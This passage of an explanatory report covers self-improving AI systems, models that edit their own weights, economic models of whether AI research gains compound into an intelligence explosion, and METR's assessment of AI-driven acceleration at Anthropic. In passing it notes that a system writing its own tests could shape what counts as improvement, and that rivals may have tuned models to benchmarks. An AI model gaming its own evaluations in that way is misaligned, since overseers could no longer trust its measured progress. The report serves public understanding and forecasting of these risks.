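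Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and it did worse than the full system. This is close to the right test, and it gives some evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. That is plausible, because changing a coding agent is itself a coding task. But the two versions soon had different archives to work from, so the comparison did not hold the starting system fixed throughout. A single run also took about two weeks, so it would take a long time to find out how much of the difference was luck.

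### AIDE²

AIDE, a research agent from the company Weco, searches a branching tree of candidate programs and refines the promising ones. In AIDE², Weco's 2026 system, an outer loop rewrites this agent and selects the better versions under a fixed budget for tests, according to AI Engineer.

The technology site Noqta reports that Weco guarded against what had misled earlier searches by hiding the true objective from the agents and testing the results on kinds of problems the search had never used, including weather forecasting. The improvements carried over to these problems, so Weco claims to have reached the first level on its own scale, "Net Positive", which requires sustained gains over a fair human baseline with the same budget.

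The second level, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to also be better at improving agents. Weco tested this by putting one of the improved agents, AIDE47, in charge of the outer loop. The search converged in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 before, but Weco does not claim that AIDE47 reached Ignition. Faster convergence is an advantage only if the final result is at least as good, since a search that gets stuck early also converges quickly. AIDE² shows how a system can get better at research tasks without a clear gain in its ability to improve research agents.

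### Models that edit weights

The next three systems change a model's weights. In the first, SIA, one model improves another. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) explains that SIA updates both the weights of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and the agent software around it. Together, the two kinds of change produce gains that neither produces alone. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which directs the process and gives the feedback, stays the same, so even a very large improvement in the open model would not show that the model directing the changes had improved.

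The same applies to an experiment that Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT published on 2 November 2026. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Much of the gain may have come from correcting one fault. Astra stopped one small model from repeating itself endlessly, but it could not improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely has that problem. The experiment shows that a strong model can sometimes repair a weak one with very small changes, but it did not test whether the repaired model could then make such edits itself.

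Two weeks later, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities reported that a model had edited its own weights. The model, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, has 27 billion weights. In each session it received its weights, a set of graded answers to practice math problems, and a workspace where it could write Python code but not use the normal training tools. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then had to submit or withdraw it.

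In the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 problems that the model had not seen. The best edit raised the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third by 0.5, which was not statistically significant. If the withdrawn edits count as no change, the average gain was about 1.4 points per session, which is a fairer guide to what one more session would bring than the best result.

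In a second task, the researchers gave the model a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten part of one of the copy's 64 layers with random noise, so it could solve almost nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found the faulty block and wrote new values, using only text-based mathematics problems as a guide. On six sets of image problems, the repaired copy recovered 83% of the original's accuracy. This suggests that the model had restored a general ability, rather than found a trick for the problems it used as a test.

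Here the improver and the improved system are the same model, as in the classic picture. But every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the edited model never did the editing. The missing experiment, a fairly simple one, would have the original and edited models each try to improve the same set of weights, with the same number of tests, over enough sessions to average out luck. A gain in mathematics might improve a model's skill at editing weights, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

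There are other reasons for caution. The work covers one family of models, and the smaller versions did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion damaged themselves with random changes. As of 26 November 2026, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication. Fan and colleagues want a person to evaluate and approve every model that another model produces.

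### When the test stops teaching

In most of these systems, people had fixed the test in advance. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), by University of Cambridge researchers working with NVIDIA and the company Flower Labs, explains that a self-improving agent's progress slows or stops once the agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. If two versions of an agent both solve every problem on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show which is better. The team has proposed a method to get past this limit, and says it could also reduce the computing that such agents need.

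To continue the process, people can write a harder test, which keeps them involved and limits the process to their pace. Alternatively, the system can produce its own tests, which removes the delay but lets it influence what counts as an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement works best when a proof checker or another strict test judges the results, and worst when a model relies on its own evaluation of its work. A system that replaces its tests would therefore need a reliable way to judge the new ones.

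A better test doesn't guarantee a better improver either. Chen, Wang and Qu cite research on "scientific amnesia", in which automated research systems get better results from one campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of how to do research.

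## When would the gains compound into an intelligence explosion?

Gains in AI research compound when each improvement speeds up the research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow once a machine could design better machines. Economists have since worked out what other conditions an explosion requires, and in their models progress can slow even after AI does all the research.

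### Research on fixed hardware

Most of these models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort pays off. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, it brings only 1.4 times the progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, then each time A doubles, the same effort produces half the percentage gain.

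Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = c R^λ A^(−β).

With a fixed number of human researchers, g falls as A rises, provided that β is positive. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding effort every year. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. Research effort is then proportional to A, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, and the growth rate becomes

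g ∝ A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates only if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though no human is delaying it.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table covers ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement, with β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

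| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

A small difference in r therefore has little effect at first but a large one after several rounds. When r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 10.4 months instead of 12, a difference that would be hard to notice in real data.

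Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but r can then reach 1.2 only if doubling the effort more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, which would rule this out. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, r is still 1.2, and each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how much less time each doubling takes.

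### Could growth become infinite?

When r is 1.2 and β is 1, the doubling times in the example never add up to more than 7.7 years, however many there are. On paper, software would become infinitely good within eight years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for this case. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can speed up its own progress without growth in human labour or computing power. Most other writers would call that an intelligence explosion too.

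In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth is less likely to approach infinity than the equations suggest. In the equations, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, someone or something has to design, train and deploy the next system first. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

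Ord illustrates the exception with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero, and training runs and chip factories can't speed up without limit.

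Growth can be extremely fast even with a minimum generation time. If four successive three-month cycles multiplied the quality of software by 2, 4, 16 and then 256, it would be more than 32,000 times as good after a year. Ord therefore considers the default outcome of a strong feedback loop to be growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time.

He also points out that the standard model describes an explosion in efficiency, since a higher A means more AI researchers of the same ability. He treats this as a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes the researchers smarter. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs, for instance, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of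 beating a fixed opponent.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. AI development could pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without passing it, for example because companies are buying more chips.

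### The tasks that AI can't do

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the rest limits the overall speed (Amdahl's law), just as the rest of a training run limits the gain from a faster kernel. Suppose AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, and the other 40% takes as long as before. A project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

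The limit loosens quickly as AI takes over the last tasks. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 9.2 times as fast. Progress could therefore look unimpressive for years and then pick up sharply. Whether it does depends largely on whether the remaining tasks, such as deciding which failed idea deserves another attempt, are just the last that AI will learn or are different in kind.

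### Experiment compute

Even a complete set of AI researchers needs chips on which to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of experiment compute K and labour L. If the two have equal shares, effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and chips can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, adding more of either input eventually stops helping without more of the other.

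Start with K and L both equal to 1, so that effort is also 1. Then keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the term L^ρ shrinks to zero, so effort can never exceed

2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | No limit |

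An elasticity of 0.5 rules out anything like an explosion, whereas one of 0.9 would allow a long period of acceleration before the limit mattered. The claim that compute is a bottleneck is therefore too vague to settle the argument.

In the long run, the three cases differ sharply. When σ is above 1, growth accelerates if r exceeds 1, as in the simple model. When σ is exactly 1 and the shares are equal, r must exceed 2, because labour supplies only half the effort. When σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

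There are good reasons both to expect the gains to compound and to doubt that they would. A large supply of careful researchers could plan experiments better, discard weak ideas earlier and learn more from small tests. But however well they reasoned, they would eventually have to test an idea in a large model to find out whether it works there.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded to prices. If chips become cheaper relative to staff and a company then buys much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gives only 27 observations. The slope of the relationship

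ln(K/L) = σ ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

came out at 2.58. With an elasticity that high, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

They then assumed that a company needs a number of near-frontier experiments rather than a quantity of computing, because a realistic test of a new idea has to grow as the leading models grow. The price of computing fell over the decade, but the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

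Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used one third as much computing as training for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The second estimate is especially fragile because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

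The second version also leaves one way around the bottleneck, which is to predict large-scale results from smaller runs. If the runs are a thousandth of the size, a company can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor fixed, but AI researchers might find better small-scale tests. Component searches already rely on such tests, with mixed results.

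### Components that reach a ceiling

Speeding up one component may produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when another component becomes the bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and the total computing cost is the sum of the two. With A₁ and A₂ as their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both start at 1 and AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, A rises by a factor of 1.8. Making the second process infinitely efficient would only double A from its starting value.

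Some components also have a limit to how much they can improve. A kernel that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Amazon's kernel search, for instance, made most of its gains early on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers say that agents have so far found only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. More agents of this kind would find the easy improvements sooner, but not the harder ones.

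Architectures have more room for improvement than kernels but are much harder to test. The components that AI can most easily improve may therefore be the first to stop yielding gains.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, capability is

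C = min(A, T) · T,

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. An automated laboratory could then produce a stream of excellent algorithms and have to wait for new data centres before it could benefit from them.

### What the record suggests about r

Estimating the return to research requires a history of both effort and results. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed estimation methods and applied them to cases including software. They estimated a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean slowing growth, but their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1. Whitfill and Wu conclude from this work that r may exceed 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies by field.

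In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought it plausible that AI progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a geometric midpoint of 1.2. The range covers outcomes from gains that quickly die out to an acceleration much sharper than the one in the table above.

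The estimates all come from years in which staff and computing power grew together, so they measure the combined effect of both. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would add only labour. If experiments are a bottleneck, the return to that extra labour would be lower than the estimates suggest.

Human researchers alone do not seem to be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues note that the 2024 survey and Eth and Davidson's report agree with research on other industries, from farming to semiconductors, that progress slows when research effort stays constant. An explosion would therefore need AI to add effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

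### Is the loop strong enough now?

The most recent estimate avoids the question of what full automation would look like. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's feedback loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition has three factors:

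(return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The first factor is r. When software grows at a constant rate, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms need a third as much computing each year to reach the same result. Staff and experiment compute also roughly tripled each year, so

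r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The third factor is about 6.5, because multiplying a model's training compute by e (about 2.7) has typically added 6.5 points to its ECI score. This assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, which Gundlach's results give reason to doubt.

There is almost no direct evidence about the second factor. The loop sustains itself if this factor exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one extra ECI point makes research 15% more productive, the research makes algorithms 15% more efficient, and the better algorithms add one more point.

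Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of how much productivity has actually risen. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. In a survey around the end of that period, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, productivity rose by 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same period.

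At 9%, one extra point eventually leads to about 0.56 points more, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. AI would substantially amplify other sources of progress, but progress would not keep accelerating if growth in staff and computing stopped.

The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and early models contributed almost nothing to research, so the return per point has probably risen.

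The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table below applies their formula to each estimate, keeping everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
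| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But that threshold would be too low if research effort has also grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know what share of spending went to the agents' computing, and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024.

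They present the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The two find no overwhelming argument that an acceleration would fizzle out, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The models discussed so far hold hardware fixed, but capable AI also earns money that can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their theory without estimating its strength. It could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone could not, but it would work more slowly because companies have to raise money and build data centres. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy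 forever.

### The sceptical reading

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.8 times on the central figures of Cunningham and colleagues. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

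Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of research. It also argues that each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the one before, because of diminishing returns, and that faster progress requires exponentially more computing and money. It adds that there is no sign yet of an acceleration.

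The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with much, but not all, of this. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are becoming harder to find. Rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion, because β can be positive while r is above 1. An explosion depends on whether AI reduces the cost of research effort faster than ideas become harder to find.

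Naam's claim about acceleration is the easiest to check against data. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Most of the measures cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The acceleration is also weak evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, because it began with a new kind of training. A stronger reply to Naam is METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, in which METR guesses that AI caused most of a later acceleration at the company.

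The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the argument from short tasks. He notes that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By late 2026, according to Patel, a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He expects AI research to progress the same way, because it too contains many modest discoveries that a persistent and capable worker can find.

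Patel's analogy has limits because AI research often needs a long training run whose result is ambiguous. A mathematician can test an idea without a data centre, and a proof checker can determine for certain whether a proof is right. The analogy is therefore most convincing for component searches with quick tests, and least convincing for the experiments that Whitfill and Wu suspect are the bottleneck.

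### Why experts disagree

Toner and colleagues describe a workshop that brought many of these views together. Most participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

| Picture | Main assumption | Result |
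|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Faster progress soon removes each bottleneck | AI multiplies research output by 10, then 100, then 1,000 |
| Fizzle | Automated research yields too little to drive further gains | Capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI never learns some of the necessary tasks | People limit the pace and stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work for people | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

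The first two pictures differ mainly in the value of r. The third adds a fixed set of tasks that AI can't do. The fourth is harder to express in the standard model because the list of tasks changes. When AI takes over coding, for instance, progress may come to depend on work that researchers previously had little time for. A benchmark based on today's research tasks would omit that work and so overstate how close AI is to fully automating research.

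New evidence may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. At the time of the workshop in July 2025, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict quick improvement. Likewise, someone expecting fast progress could see momentum in a rising share of automated tasks. Someone expecting slow progress could reply that the rise could mean only that AI is finishing the tasks that are easy to describe and check, and is about to reach the ones that aren't.

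According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, many people revised their forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic, including the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that much of the information was already public, so people may have been responding more to a source they trusted than to new facts. A year earlier, the median expert in a METR survey gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave 8%.

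Participants at the workshop also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect other fields. Some thought that a system able to do such research would be good at almost everything else. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field, or years of trial and error in subjects such as medicine, where experts can't find answers by reasoning alone. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, than in broad ones. Narrow acceleration could produce breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier work changed slowly.

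Despite these differences, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now. Much of an acceleration could happen inside a few companies, which often use their best models for research before releasing them. Outsiders might see little of it until the resulting systems began to operate in the wider world.

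## How much is AI speeding up AI development now?

Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion after studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence from the published version, and critics have offered other explanations for what remains.

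### METR's access and estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, lists the data, which include test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code volumes and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few items. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

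The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's internal benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points per year after October 2025) / (points per year before).

Anthropic's progress on this index has sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

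METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. It puts the speed-up on well-specified tasks at around 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The interval reflects the scatter of the scores around the trend, but not other doubts, such as whether the benchmarks represent the work that matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons why the index could mislead. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could also understate the change. For example, AI's scores in mathematics have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

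METR's estimate depends heavily on unreleased Anthropic models that outsiders can't test. It is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes these newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of them finished training between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

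The estimate has also become more stable as Anthropic has added models. When the company first reported a faster trend, in April 2026, the size of the change depended on which model it chose as the start of the new trend. If the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, because the new trend then covered a very short period. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. Almost every version showed a roughly twofold speed-up, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

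Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its faster progress is weaker evidence of how fast the field as a whole is moving.

### What Anthropic removed

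METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only that this had happened and which of its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

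Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

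That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding every broad measure of how much AI has contributed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more detailed data on its own use of AI. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report.

Even the people with complete access did not settle the question. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Some of them had not expected this, because steady progress already requires more effort each year and a doubling requires far more.

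Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it reports how much AI is speeding up its work. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company that improves its product ever faster. But it has also promised costly safety measures once AI speeds up its progress enough, which gives it a reason to report a lower number.

### A steeper trend or a single jump?

Toby Ord has proposed a lower estimate. As Rodriguez explains, Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off rise in ability. If this explains part of the increase, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

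The old rate was 15 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 means a gain of 28.5 points in a year, and a speed-up of 1.4 means 21. Ord's interpretation therefore implies that the jump supplied roughly 7.5 points. The two interpretations fit the past about equally well, but Anthropic should gain about 28 points again next year if the whole trend is steeper, and about 21 if there was a jump, unless it makes another leap in size.

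METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at the same average rate for years and still arrive in large steps. Progress will look unusually fast over a short period that includes one of those steps.

One early result supports him. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on the old trend. If all of Anthropic's research had sped up, a smaller model released at the same time should have benefited too. But Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos to have contributed much to it, and the later models in METR's analysis make a jump alone less likely. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and finds that it fits a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which suggests that both happened.

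The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but only someone who has seen that evidence can judge how strong it is.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025.

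This seriously challenges METR's account of the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks that a new training method or a burst of hiring could have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Yet OpenAI's acceleration also lasted, and it began before coding agents were much help in research. However, METR saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not, and METR already accepts that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

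The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic got a late benefit from a new training method, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should speed up further as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

Public data offer a partial check on METR's result. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli analysed the data expecting to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong.

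### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae notes that METR is very uncertain about this number, and most of the reasoning behind it is redacted.

The guess implies that AI less than doubles Anthropic's progress. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before October 2025. The increase equals one unit of the old rate, of which AI supplies 0.8. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it

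2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times

as fast as it would otherwise be. With Ord's estimate of 1.4 and the same 80%, the answer is about 1.3. Both calculations assume that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If it was already helping a little, its total effect is somewhat larger.

The published evidence for AI's role is mainly timing and interviews. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a great deal, and one said their team had found promising directions only because people could try out many ideas with Claude. But the timing also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, so it can't show which explanation is right.

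In April, after interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research and said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. If that is right, AI's contribution must have grown quickly between the spring and October. METR thinks that it has grown over time.

Naam mentions another possible explanation for the speed-up, which is that companies are putting in money and other resources at a faster rate. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that this probably accounts for much of it, but they do not determine what share AI contributed. Greater investment and AI assistance also overlap, since a company that spends more on running coding agents increases both.

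METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by completing projects alone. It saw some signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more. McCandlish similarly said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR also saw no shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in it.

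### Code, productivity and progress

Other measures suggest much larger gains than METR's. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code per day as before, and staff who used the company's best internal model in October said it made them around 12 times as productive. These gains seem hard to reconcile with the company progressing only twice as fast.

Neither number measures useful work very well. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts the quantity of code and not its quality. An agent may write a long program where an expert would write a short one, or write tools that nobody would have bothered to build before.

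People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used the AI of early 2025, so it doesn't measure how much today's far stronger models help, but it does show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

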